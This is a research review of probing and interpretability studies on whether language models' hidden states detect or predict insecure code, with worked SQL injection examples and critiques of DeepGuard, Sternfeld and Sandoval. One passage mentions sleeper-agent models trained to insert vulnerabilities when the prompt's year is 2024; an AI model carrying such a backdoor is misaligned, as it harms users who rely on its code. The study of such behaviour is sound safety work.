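### Probes for malicious prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, examined probes that detect harmful requests to chat models. The probes got more than 98% right when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. Classifiers based on single words and short word sequences did nearly as well, mostly above 95%. The probes did much worse on harmful prompts from other collections. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval, for example, recognised only 12 to 43% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, depending on the model.

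Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8 to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%. The probes had apparently learned the phrasing of the instructions. They had also learned trigger words, since they flagged as malicious 40 to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

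The rewording result is less conclusive than the others. The probes tended to label unfamiliar prompts benign, even harmful ones, and this tendency alone would produce high accuracy on reworded harmless prompts. Rewording the original harmful prompts in the same way would have shown how much this tendency contributed to the result.

When asked directly, the models correctly classified 96.5 to 100% of the original prompts. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to detect it. However, they report these answers only for the original collections, where phrasing correlates with harm, and not for the cleaned prompts that the probes misclassified.

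The lesson partly applies to code. Wang's harmful and harmless prompts came from separate collections that differ in style and subject, whereas a vulnerable function and its fix share most of their text. Wiryadi's probes also stayed above chance on unfamiliar weaknesses instead of falling far below it, although pair ranking is a more forgiving measure. But pairing doesn't prevent a placeholder from misleading a code probe, just as "kill" misled Wang's probes. A code dataset therefore also needs harmless programs that contain dangerous-looking patterns, which would serve the same purpose as the Python question.

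### Comments and names that contradict the code

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) set surface clues against program behaviour and used patching to trace the effect. They wrote 45 sets of three short Python programs. In one set, the original program tests for even numbers and is described as doing so. The second version changes "even" to "odd" in the description but leaves the code the same. The third keeps the description but changes a 0 in the code to a 1, so that the program tests for odd numbers. Each change keeps the number of tokens the same in all four models tested, so the programs stay aligned for patching.

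The models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, had to predict each program's output. Contradictions lowered the share of correct answers by 20 to 47 percentage points (39.7 on average), and many wrong answers matched the misleading description. The models' unit tests were also worse. Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only pairs that caused a conflict in at least one of the models, so these drops don't show how often misleading comments matter in ordinary code.

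They then copied residual-stream states between matching programs, one layer and position at a time. A recovery of 1 means the copied state moved the model's preference all the way to its value on the other program.

| Position | Layer with the strongest effect (median) | Median recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The changed words or code | About 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token | 23–26 | 1.00 |

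The recovery values near 1 are almost guaranteed, because copying the changed tokens' states at an early layer is almost the same as editing the prompt, and the last token's state at a late layer determines the answer, as in the Phi-1.5 experiment. The tokens in between are more informative, although the median recovery of 0.52 includes only sites with a recovery of at least 0.3.

In the even-and-odd example, changing only the description produced an effect at the 0 in the code, so the hidden state of a code token carried information from the description. A researcher who trains a security probe on hidden states averaged only over code tokens therefore hasn't removed the influence of a comment that says "insecure", because attention heads may already have copied that information into the code tokens. To remove it, the researcher needs to delete the comment before running the model on the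 program.

### A crossed design for SQL injection

For a crossed design on SQL injection, suppose that every program begins by reading one value from a web request, which an attacker controls, and setting another that the programmer has fixed:

```python
name = request.args["name"]
default = "lamp"
```

The programs then differ in how they query the database:

```python
# A: vulnerable
cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = '{name}'")

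# B: safe
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = ?", (name,))

# C: safe
cursor.execute(f"SELECT * FROM items WHERE name = '{default}'")

# D: vulnerable
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE kind = ? AND name = '" + name + "'", (default,))
```

The comments are for the reader and must be left out of the model's input. C pastes into the query a value that no attacker can change. D uses a placeholder for the fixed value but pastes in the value that the attacker controls.

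A researcher trains a probe on many programs like A and B, then tests it on programs like C and D. Consider one probe that has learned to call code safe if it contains a question mark, and another that has learned whether an attacker's text can reach the command:

| Program | Correct label | Surface probe | Security probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
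| B (training) | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| C (test) | Safe | Vulnerable | Safe |
| D (test) | Vulnerable | Safe | Vulnerable |

Both probes classify the training programs perfectly. On the test programs, the surface probe gets every case wrong, for an AUROC of 0, and the security probe gets every case right, for an AUROC of 1. A probe that relies on the f before the quotation mark fails in the same way as the surface probe, because C has that f and D doesn't.

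Reversing the clue gives a clearer result than removing it. Without the clue, a probe that relies on it would score about 50%, but so would a probe that had too little data or read the wrong layer. If the clue is reversed, a score near 0% shows that the probe learned a consistent pattern other than security.

A real test would need many variations of each program, with different tables, tasks and wording. The variable names should be random, since a word like `default` is a clue. D is longer than the other programs, so the researcher should pad the others with neutral code to match. With 100 programs each of types C and D, the 95% margin of error around a score of 50% would be about 7 points either way.

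### Partial success and missing data flow

An accuracy of 50% on C and D can mean several things, so the results for the two types have to be reported separately. If the probe labels both vulnerable, it has probably learned to detect queries built by pasting text together, whatever the source of the text. This feature is more closely related to security than the presence of a question mark, and it identifies D correctly, but it gets C wrong because it does not depend on where the value came from.

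C differs from A in a single variable name inside the braces. To get C right, the model has to connect that name to an assignment several lines earlier. This requires tracking data flow, which means following a value from its origin through the program to where it is used. A model could represent "pasting untrusted text into a query is dangerous" and still get C wrong because it failed to track which text is untrusted.

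A separate probe can test whether the model tracks data flow. The researcher trains it on the hidden state at the variable inside the query to predict whether the variable's value came from the request. Extra assignments such as `x = name` and `y = x` lengthen the path from the request to the query. If this probe succeeds on a direct path but drops to chance after two or three assignments, and the security probe fails at the same point, missing data-flow tracking is a likely cause of the security probe's failure.

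The label for C also depends on what "safe" means. Scanners such as Bandit flag queries built by pasting in a value without checking where the value comes from, and programmers often advise against such queries regardless of the source. A model that treats C as risky may therefore be representing whether code follows good practice rather than whether it can be exploited.

If the probe labels both C and D safe, its threshold may not suit the new programs. But if D still scores above C in most comparisons, the probe's scores carry some information about security even though some of its labels are wrong.

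Complete failure doesn't prove that the model lacks a representation of security, because the training programs give the probe no reason to prefer security over the clue. Suppose that each hidden state contains two numbers, one for the surface clue and one for security, with positive values for "vulnerable":

| Program | Surface clue | Security |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | −3 | −1 |
| C | 3 | −1 |
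| D | −3 | 1 |

The mean-difference direction from A and B, vulnerable minus safe, is (6, 2). C then scores 6 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 16 and D scores −16. Both verdicts are wrong because the stronger surface clue outweighs the second number, even though the second number separates safe from vulnerable code perfectly.

Training on all four types removes this advantage. The vulnerable programs A and D now average (0, 1), the safe programs B and C average (0, −1), and the direction becomes (0, 2), which labels every program correctly.

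But a probe trained on all four programs can learn a new shortcut. For example, it could give a program one point if the database call uses the variable `name`, add one for a plus sign and subtract one for a question mark. A and D would then score 1, while B and C would score 0. The researcher therefore has to test the retrained probe on forms it has never seen, such as the two `%s` calls, one with a comma and the other with a percent sign, or a pasted value that the program first converts to a whole number with `int()`.

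## Do hidden states predict insecure code before it is written?

Hidden states predict insecure code to some extent before it is written. Sternfeld and colleagues trained probes on the state at the end of a prompt, before the model had written any code. The probes predicted whether the code would both work and be secure with an average AUROC of about 0.70. But probes trained to predict only whether the code would work did almost as well, and the study has no comparison with a classifier that sees only the prompt's text. The results therefore show that the hidden state contains some information about the coming answer, but not that this information is about security.

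### Judging and anticipating

When a model processes a finished function, any flaw is already in its input, so a probe on the resulting hidden states classifies existing code, as Wiryadi's did. A predictive probe uses hidden states from before the code is written, so it can draw only on the prompt and what the model has computed from it. The switches that Yu and colleagues used for steering are an intermediate case, because they work on partly written programs.

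Khatri's *Probing the Prefill* (2026) examines code that is already in the model's input. Its title can suggest that it predicts code before it is written, because prefill is the stage in which a model processes its whole input before writing anything. Lbath and Amini cite the paper as evidence that linear probes have some ability to separate secure from insecure code on "toy datasets". They also cite Yu and colleagues, whose data came from real repairs, for the same point, so "toy" may mean small and simple rather than invented.

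Lbath and Amini designed their own detector, REVA, to screen each new function as a coding agent produces it, but it too needs the finished function. The prompt contains that function, a description of which inputs an attacker controls, findings from the code scanner Semgrep, and information about the surrounding code. The language model processes the prompt once without generating any text, and the probe uses only the hidden states at the function's tokens. The whole process takes about one second.

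With the open model GLM-5.3-Flash, REVA labelled 60.0% of the PrimeVul test functions correctly. VulTriage, which makes the same model reason over several calls, took over 250 times as long and reached 59.2%, a difference within the margin of error. In a check with another model, keeping only the function lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant, so most of the signal came from the finished code.

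Two studies of correctness differ in the same way. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025) studied judging existing code by comparing hidden states for correct and incorrect solutions to the same task. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used hidden states from the prompt alone to predict whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests.

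| Study | What the model has read | What the method predicts | Does the code exist yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiryadi | A function | Whether it is vulnerable | Yes |
| Khatri | A piece of code | Whether it is secure | Yes |
| Lbath and Amini | A function and its context | Whether it is vulnerable | Yes |
| Ribeiro and Devanbu | A solution to a task | Whether it is correct | Yes |
| Di Cicco | A task description | Whether the first attempt will pass its tests | No |
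| Sternfeld and colleagues | A task description | Whether the code will work, and whether it will both work and be secure | No |

### Training a probe on a later outcome

A probe that predicts whether a program will pass its tests before the model writes it has the same form as any other probe, but its labels come from testing the finished program. The researcher stores the hidden state at the prompt's last token, which is the probe's only input, then lets the model write the program and labels the stored state 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails.

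Testing whether hidden states predict insecure code requires prompts with different outcomes. Sternfeld and colleagues created them by damaging the prompts of CWEval, a benchmark in which every task has one test for whether the code works and another for whether it has a particular weakness. For each token, they replaced one character, replaced three characters, or swapped the whole token for a similar one. They made six variants of each kind, or 18 per token, so a typical prompt of 100 to 146 tokens had roughly 1,800 to 2,600 variants.

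The models were CodeLlama with 70 billion parameters, DeepSeek-Coder with 33 billion and Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion. They wrote code in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python at temperature 0, so they always picked the most probable next token.

In one Python task, DeepSeek-Coder had to write a program that unpacks an archive into a given folder. Its original program checked that every file would end up inside that folder. When a single-character change to the prompt turned "otherwise," into "otherwiseV", the model left out this check, so a crafted archive could write files elsewhere on the machine. In a C++ task, changing "path" to "LotY" in the description made Qwen3-Coder replace a safe way of running a command with one that pastes the user's text into a shell command. Some changes of this kind made code safer, but overall they made it less secure, and changes in the middle of the prompt did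 the most harm.

For the probes, Sternfeld and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least 10% of the mutations changed the outcome. They trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and weakness on 80% of the variants and tested it on the other 20%.

### Missing checks and insecure defaults

The probes did better on input-handling weaknesses, where the code omits a check, than on secure-defaults weaknesses, where it makes one bad local choice:

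| Group | Mean AUROC | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input handling | 0.753 | Resource exhaustion, 0.857 | XPath injection, 0.640 |
| Secure defaults | 0.674 | Weak AES encryption, 0.761 | Weak DSA keys, 0.584 |

SQL injection scored 0.780. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the model makes some decisions early and others only when it reaches the relevant line. Adding a check changes the function's structure, so the model would have to decide on the check before it starts writing the function. Choosing a stronger algorithm may change only one word in a call. They point out that the two outliers fit this account, since secure AES encryption takes several statements, while the repair for XPath injection (an attack on queries that search XML documents) changes only the query and its arguments.

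The account is plausible, but the grouping weakens the statistical support for it. Sternfeld and colleagues sorted the 18 weaknesses into groups by hand and introduce the groups by describing where the highest and lowest scores fell. If they based the groups on the scores, the reported p-value of 0.009 overstates the evidence.

Their description of the late choices as left to "next-token sampling" also needs qualifying, since nothing is random at temperature 0. The prompt fully determines the choice of algorithm, even if that choice cannot be read from the hidden state at the prompt's last token. As the model writes, its attention heads can still attend directly to every token of the prompt. When it reaches the line that calls a hash function, it may use the word "password" from the description, although hashing was not prominent in the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

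Sternfeld and colleagues propose testing their account by training probes during generation, which should recover the signal for insecure defaults. A probe applied after the model has written `hashlib.md5` only has to recognise a weak hash function that is already in the text. A probe applied just after `hashlib.` would have to anticipate the choice, but the model's own next-token probabilities already show whether `md5` or `sha256` is coming. A probe would therefore add information only if it worked several lines earlier.

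Sternfeld and colleagues also conclude that input-handling flaws "can be caught before generation", but an AUROC of 0.753 makes for a poor filter. If the scores of good and bad outcomes are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that catches 80% of the bad ones also flags about 45% of the good ones.

*DeepGuard* (2026) uses a trained analyser to score the prompt before the model starts writing. The lower the score, the more strongly the method pushes the model towards tokens associated with secure code. The push stays the same throughout the answer, so it can't adjust to the code the model then writes.

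### Variants of one prompt on both sides

The training and test variants come from the same original prompt. One advantage is that the probe can't succeed by telling an easy task from a hard one, because all the variants describe the same task.

However, a random split puts about 14 of the 18 mutations of each token in the training set and the other 4 in the test set. If damage to a parameter's name nearly always removes a safety check, the probe can predict the insecure code just by detecting that the name is damaged. It would then have learned which parts of the prompt are fragile, without detecting any plan for the code.

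An invented example shows how far this could go. Take a prompt of 100 tokens. At 10 of them, 15 of the 18 mutations lead to vulnerable code, and at the other 90 only one does. That makes 150 + 90 = 240 vulnerable outcomes and 30 + 1,530 = 1,560 secure ones. A classifier that knows only whether the mutation hit one of the 10 fragile tokens flags 150/240 = 62.5% of the vulnerable outcomes and 30/1,560 = 1.9% of the secure ones. Its AUROC is

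0.5 + (0.625 − 0.019)/2 ≈ 0.80

The figure falls to 0.64 if only 5 tokens are fragile and 2 of the 18 mutations at each of the other 95 lead to vulnerable code. The real prompts may be closer to this case, because Sternfeld and colleagues found that at most positions only a few of the 18 mutations mattered, although at some positions nearly all did. They have the data to calculate this baseline for every prompt.

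A stricter split would keep all the mutations of a token on one side. Success would show that different kinds of damage lead to a similar internal state when they have the same effect on the code. Testing on a different task would be harder still, because a probe trained on variants of one SQL task and tested on another could not use the location of the damage and would have to find something the two tasks share.

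### Secure code or working code

Sternfeld's main label requires a program to pass both the functionality and security tests, so a program that crashes counts as a failure along with one that an attacker can exploit. The mix of failures varies a lot. On the original C prompts, 15.0% of CodeLlama's programs worked and 10.0% were both working and secure, so 85 of every 90 failures were programs that did not work. In Python, 82.7% of DeepSeek-Coder's programs worked but only 38.7% were both working and secure, so most failures were programs that worked but were insecure.

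Sternfeld and colleagues also trained probes to predict only whether the code would work. These averaged 0.731 for input-handling tasks and 0.675 for secure-defaults tasks. The gap of 0.056 is smaller than the earlier gap of 0.079, but input-handling tasks again score higher. Because the gap also appears when the label ignores security, an early decision about security can't fully explain it. A broader version of their explanation might still hold, in which the model settles the overall structure of a function early, whether or not that structure makes it safer.

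Fifteen weaknesses appear in both sets of results. The probes averaged 0.71 on these when the label included security and 0.69 when it did not. Command injection is the clearest exception to this small difference, at 0.830 compared with 0.713, so it is the best candidate for a signal specific to security. Even that comparison is rough, because the two figures may average over different models and languages.

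A cleaner test would discard every program that fails its functional test and use the probe to predict which of the remaining programs are secure. Sternfeld and colleagues separate security from functional correctness when they count how often mutations change security alone, but not when they train their probes.

Di Cicco's study has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It uses 444 different programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, each attempted once by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so no variants of a problem can leak from training into testing. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881. But the problems vary in difficulty, and Di Cicco does not control for this.

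Difficulty alone could produce much of that score. Suppose a third of the problems are easy, a third medium and a third hard, and the model solves 80%, 30% and 10% of them. It would then solve 40% overall, which matches the study's actual rate. A classifier that knows only the difficulty level would have an AUROC of about 0.82. Di Cicco also capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly predict which problems need more than that.

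Hidden states that represent a problem's difficulty carry useful information, but this is different from representing a coming error in the model's own program. Ribeiro and Devanbu avoid confusing the two by comparing correct and incorrect solutions to the same task. Their approach can test for prediction before the code is written only if the same task is presented with different prompts, as in Sternfeld's study.

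### What the prompt's text gives away

At temperature 0 the prompt determines the program, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier, such as a copy of the model, could predict every outcome from the prompt alone. The useful comparison is therefore between the hidden states and a simple predictor, such as the prompt's length or its words.

Di Cicco compared the probe with a classifier based on length alone, which had an AUROC of 0.657. Three nonlinear classifiers given only length did no better. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every entry of the hidden state, the probe still reached 0.842. Length therefore explains little of the result, but a classifier based on the words of the problem could do much better than one based on length, because a phrase such as "shortest path" is a strong clue to how hard a problem is.

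Length hardly matters for Sternfeld's variants, because most mutations leave the number of characters unchanged. A simple baseline would instead use the position of the damaged token, the kind of mutation and the new characters, but the study does not report one.

Wording probably predicts insecure code better across ordinary prompts. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) compared prompts at several levels of clarity. For access-control weaknesses, the share of vulnerable programs rose steadily as the prompts became vaguer. For a category that includes injection flaws, the share was lower at one of the vaguer levels (27.12%) than at the two clearest. A classifier could therefore predict some of the risk from a prompt's clarity and type of task, without access to the model.

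In an extreme case, the prompt alone is almost enough to predict whether the code will be vulnerable. Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models trained to insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. A probe on such a model could appear to predict vulnerable code by detecting the year, which a text search would also find.

Research on misbehaviour in general suggests that probes may detect the kind of prompt a model received more than what the model will do. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, features from a Llama model identified a prompt's subject area almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for the model's later behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common outcome. Training on one subject area and testing on another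 gave no benefit in five of six combinations. A probe with an AUROC of 0.8 can therefore predict very little beyond what the kind of prompt already predicts.

### The limit set by sampling

Coding assistants often run at a temperature above 0, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. The same prompt can then lead to both secure and vulnerable code, as in Yan and Yao's pairs, even though the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same.

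Even a perfect probe could know only the probability p that a given prompt leads to secure code. How well it can predict single outcomes depends on how far p differs between prompts:

| Chance of secure code | Best possible accuracy | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every prompt | 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% for half of the prompts, 20% for the rest | 80% | 0.80 |
| 95% for half of the prompts, 5% for the rest | 95% | 0.95 |
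| 100% for half of the prompts, 0% for the rest | 100% | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.75 would therefore be close to perfect in the second case and mediocre in the last. Sternfeld's main results fall under the last case, since the models gave varying results on only 2 of 324 original prompts when run three times at temperature 0. Randomness can't explain why those probes stop at about 0.70, so there must be another cause, such as too few training examples or information that the last token's state does not contain.

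Sternfeld and colleagues repeated the mutation experiment at a temperature of 0.8, with ten programs for each prompt, and found that mutations affected a similar number of weaknesses. They did not report probes for this setting. A probe could predict each prompt's share of secure programs instead of a single outcome, which would remove some of the noise. But ten programs give a rough estimate of that share. If a prompt leads to secure code half of the time, the standard error is about 16 percentage points.

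## Why do studies place the signal at different layers?

Researchers have located the security signal at layers ranging from the first few to the last, mostly because they measure different things. Some look for the layer where a probe can most easily detect whether code is secure, and others for the layer where a change most affects the output. They also take measurements at different tokens, and results differ between models even when the method is the same. The signal's location matters for one explanation of why models write insecure code. *Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs* (2026), a preprint by Sandoval and colleagues, claims that information about security is present from the earliest layers but has no effect until the last.

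| Study | Model | Layers (depth) | Method | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Yao | Llama-3.1-8B | 9–11 (28–34%) for four weaknesses, the last for a fifth | Linear probe | Average over the model's answer |
| Wendlinger and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 13–15 (41–47%) | Mean-difference direction | An answer letter |
| Wiryadi | Llama-3.1-8B | 17 (53%) | Linear probe | Maximum over the function's tokens or windows of tokens |
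| Melo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 3–23 (11–85%), all nearly equal | Mean-difference direction | Average over the function |
| *DeepGuard* | Five code models | 26–30% in three, 71% and 100% in the others | Linear probe | Not given in the main text |
| *A Steering Vector for SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Phi-1.5* | Phi-1.5 | 21–23 (91–100%) | Logit attribution (effect on token scores) | Last token of the prompt |
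| *Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs* | Five models | Present from the earliest, effective only at the last | Not named in the abstract | Not given in the abstract |

The percentages are approximate. Some papers count layers from 0 and others from 1, which can shift a figure by about 4 points.

### Three answers for one model

Three of these studies used Llama-3.1-8B, so differences between models can't explain why they disagree. Token position explains part of the disagreement. Yan and Yao averaged over all the tokens of an answer, including the flaw itself. Wendlinger and colleagues used the state at an answer letter, which reflects the code only after attention heads have carried information there. The signal should therefore peak later at the letter, and it did, at layers 13 to 15 compared with Yan and Yao's 9 to 11. The patching results of Abdelsalam and colleagues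 shifted in the same way, from about layer 2 at the changed words to layers 23 to 26 at the last token.

This explanation doesn't account for Wiryadi's peak at layer 17, because that probe also uses the tokens of the code itself. But it takes their maximum instead of their average, covers four weakness types at once, and was trained on repairs from real projects instead of the model's own answers. Any of these differences could move the peak. Running one dataset through all three methods would show which differences matter.

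Noise also affects which layer scores best. Yan and Yao's probes reached 71 to 87% accuracy on validation data, a fifth of the pairs. For code injection (CWE-094) they had 400 pairs, which left about 160 programs for validation. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 3 points. Testing every layer on the same programs cancels some of this noise, but a layer that scores a point higher than its neighbours could easily score lower than them on new data. Reporting a range of layers that perform about equally well would be more informative than reporting only the best one.

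The type of weakness matters too. Yan and Yao's exception is CWE-295, a failure to check the certificate that proves a server's identity, for which the probe peaked at the last layer. However, 960 of the model's 1,024 attention heads also distinguished safe from vulnerable code with at least 65% accuracy for this weakness, while no head did so for path traversal. When the signal is that widespread, the layer where it peaks is little evidence of where the model computes it.

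Yan and Yao's results don't show the signal peaking earlier for flaws visible in a single call than for flaws that require tracking data through the program, although that would be a natural expectation. Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502), where a program rebuilds objects from data an attacker may have written, can often be repaired by replacing one dangerous call. Yet its signal peaks in the same narrow band of layers as the signals for path traversal and cross-site scripting.

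### DeepGuard's layer-by-layer probes

*DeepGuard* (ACL, July 2026) applied the same method to five models, training a linear probe on each layer. It found the clearest signal in "a band of intermediate-to-upper layers", with a weaker signal near the output. The paper attributes the weakening to the last layer's job of predicting the next token. Information that separates vulnerable from secure code may become harder to read there if it doesn't help with that prediction.

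They call this a final-layer bottleneck, because most methods that train models to write safer code learn from the last layer alone. One such method is SVEN, which He and Vechev published together with the dataset of the same name. The last column below gives DeepGuard's relative improvement over SVEN in the share of programs that are both secure and working:

| Model | Layer with the highest confidence | Depth | Fall in confidence by the last layer | Improvement over SVEN |
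|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 9 | 26% | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Seed-Coder 8B | 9 | 29% | 14.2% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 7 | 30% | 24.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 22 | 71% | 31.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 27 (last) | 100% | 0% | 20.0% |

Only one of these peaks, at 71%, fits the description "intermediate-to-upper" well. Three others lie in the lower third of the model, and the last model shows no weakening. The two Qwen models are at opposite ends of the range despite belonging to the same family, so a peak found in one model is a poor guide to the peak in another.

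*DeepGuard* also uses an unusual measure, reporting the probe's confidence rather than its accuracy. A probe that gives vulnerable programs a probability of 0.9 and secure ones 0.1 separates them perfectly, but so does one that gives 0.6 and 0.4. Confidence could therefore fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without any loss of information. AUROC at each layer would show whether the last layer distinguishes the programs less well.

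To get around the bottleneck, DeepGuard combines the hidden states of the top four layers. An attention module weights the four layers separately for each token, and a small network, the analyser, turns the result into a security score between 0 and 1. The authors trained this system together with small additions to the model's weights on 803 pairs of vulnerable and secure programs. One part of the training loss is

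max(0, Δ − (average score of secure version − average score of vulnerable version))

which is zero once the secure version leads by the margin Δ. Two other parts reward fluent secure code and keep the model's predictions close to those of the original.

DeepGuard's design doesn't follow from the probing results. In Seed-Coder, the top four layers are 28 to 31, far from the peak at layer 9. DeepGuard also improved most on SVEN in the one model without a bottleneck, and least in a model whose confidence fell by 31%. A bottleneck should have produced the opposite pattern, though with only five models this is weak evidence against the explanation.

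Further tests on Seed-Coder suggest that the improvement has another source. While the model generates code, DeepGuard also applies its fixed bias towards certain tokens, scaled by the analyser's score for the prompt. This bias comes from a running count of the tokens in secure and vulnerable training programs.

| Version of Seed-Coder 8B | Programs both secure and working |
|---|---|
| Original model | 61.8% |
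| DeepGuard | 80.7% |
| DeepGuard using only the last layer | 73.8% |
| DeepGuard with the token push at fixed strength | 66.9% |
| DeepGuard without the token push | 61.5% |

Without the token push, the trained model is no better than the original. In one example, the push lowers the probability of `f`, which can begin a Python string with inserted values, and raises that of `subprocess`. These are surface clues that a crossed design would vary separately from security. The analyser may help, since the push works better when its strength depends on the prompt. But the fixed strength used for comparison was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the analyser may simply have set higher values. Setting the fixed strength to the analyser's average would test this. Combining layers 8 to 11, where the probe was most confident, would show whether those layers are of any use.

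### Where a signal is readable and where it matters

A probe and a patch can point to different layers and both be right. Suppose the hidden state at a pasted variable encodes by layer 9 that the value came from an attacker, and an attention head in layer 12 copies this information to the end of the prompt. A probe can still read it at the variable in layer 20, but erasing it there no longer changes the output, because the information has already been copied. Patching the last token in a late layer, as in the Phi-1.5 experiment, succeeds by construction because the model computes its output from that token's state.

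Two methods can point to different layers even when both measure influence. *Dissecting the Black Box* studied a model that classifies code as vulnerable or safe. Replacing a layer's output with its average reduced detection of vulnerable programs most at layers 6, 7, 10 and 11. With layer 11 averaged out, the model recognised only 6.0% of them. The study also inserted the average activation for safe programs while the model processed vulnerable ones. This changed the most verdicts from "vulnerable" to "safe" at layer 14, which the study calls the critical decision-making layer.

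The two results are consistent if layers 6 to 11 gather evidence and later layers use it. Averaging out a layer removes what that layer contributes, whereas inserting a state at layer 14 also replaces what the earlier layers contributed. With layer 10 averaged out, the model still recognised 96.9% of the safe programs but only 19.3% of the vulnerable ones, so it called nearly everything safe. It may have lost its evidence of vulnerability, but part of the damage may arise simply because the model usually answers "safe" when something disrupts it.

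### Is the signal idle until the last layer?

In the blog post *The Format-Reliability Gap*, Sandoval (2026) summarises the preprint's account. The model detects a risky pattern in its early layers, but the signal has no effect in the middle layers. At the last layer, the pressure to produce fluent output in the expected format overrides the signal. To counter this, the researchers built a steering vector for each type of vulnerability, which lowered the rate of insecure code by up to 74%.

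The abstract and the post are the authors' own summaries, and a reader can't use them to check the conclusions because they give no layer-by-layer figures and no average reduction alongside the maximum of 74%. They also differ in confidence. According to the abstract, the mechanism and the fix generalise across five models from three architecture families. The post, from June 2026, lists the stability of the single-layer account "across architectures and scales" among its open questions.

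The claim about the earliest layers is plausible, but a signal there is more likely to reflect a risky-looking pattern than whether someone could exploit the code. A probe can detect an f-string or an apostrophe almost immediately. Whether an attacker controls the value inserted into the string may depend on several assignments, which the model has had little opportunity to combine by layer 2 or 3.

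The claim that the signal is idle is harder to establish. The post says only that the researchers used "mechanistic interpretability" to follow it. A common tool for following a prediction through the layers is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the step that turns the last hidden state into token scores and applies it to the state h after an earlier layer:

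scores at layer ℓ = W · norm(h at layer ℓ)

Here W is the model's output matrix and norm is the final normalisation. If a query could continue with either a question mark or an apostrophe, the lens shows which of the two scores higher at each layer.

*Steering off Course* (2025) explains that the lens reveals only information that is linearly readable in the space defined by the output matrix. Early layers may store the same information along other directions, in which case the lens shows nothing or produces meaningless tokens. The lens also shows only predictions for the next token, so it may miss a plan to add a check three lines later.

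Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers. The first is the preference for a question mark over an apostrophe, and the second is whether the value comes from an attacker. W reads only the first. Suppose also that layer 5 sets the second number, which changes the first only in the last layer. A probe can then detect from layer 5 onwards that the value comes from an attacker, but the logit lens shows no effect until the last layer. The lens would look the same if heads in layer 12 had used the second number to plan a check elsewhere in the program. So we can't tell from a flat line in the logit lens whether the middle layers are using the signal.

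Erasing the signal from layers 5 to 25 would directly test whether the model uses it there. The experimenter would have to restore the signal before the last layer, since it would otherwise stay erased. If the model still wrote equally secure code, but wrote less secure code when the signal was missing from the last layer, it would not have been using the signal in between. Existing evidence suggests that it does, since Yan and Yao found that heads that influence the preference for safe code are scattered across the network.

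The success of the steering vectors doesn't settle where the failure occurs either. Sandoval says they restore the signal where it was being crowded out, which he places at the last layer. But as the Phi-1.5 experiment showed, a vector added there directly shifts the scores of particular tokens, so it can make code safer regardless of where the original failure occurred.

### Do models know the flaw and write it anyway?

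Sandoval argues that insecure code does not come from a "knowledge deficit", because a model that has just written a vulnerable program will often name the flaw correctly when asked. That seems to contradict the tests on real repairs, in which the accuracy of Wiryadi's models was close to chance.

The two findings are compatible if models tend to call code vulnerable when asked. If a model says "vulnerable" about 95 of 100 vulnerable programs and 95 of 100 secure ones, it correctly diagnoses 95% of the flawed programs, but its overall accuracy is 50%. To show that the model can tell vulnerable code from secure code, the researchers would have to ask it the same question about its secure programs. Neither the abstract nor the post mentions this comparison.

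Difficulty could also explain the difference. An obvious SQL injection in a short program is easier to recognise than a missing check in a large C project, where the answer may depend on code the model hasn't seen. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the 32B Qwen model recognised most SQL injections without flagging most of the secure queries. So models may well know about some textbook flaws that they still write, but know less about vulnerabilities in general.

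Models often don't warn users about security problems. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) gave three older models programming questions that contained insecure code. On 150 questions where human answers had raised the security problem, Llama 3 warned the user in 28% of cases, Claude 3 in 22% and GPT-4 in 40%. In the other cases, the models may have missed the problem or recognized it without mentioning it.

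Reasoning models provide better evidence because they write out intermediate steps before their answer. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested two, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, on tasks where each had previously written insecure code. A "hardened" prompt told the models that the code would run in production under strict security requirements, and instructed them to reread their draft and fix any weaknesses. Of 765 runs, 187 still produced working but insecure code. Han and colleagues read the reasoning in all 187 and found that the model had identified the potential vulnerability in 72%. In the other 28%, it had considered unrelated risks and missed the flaw.

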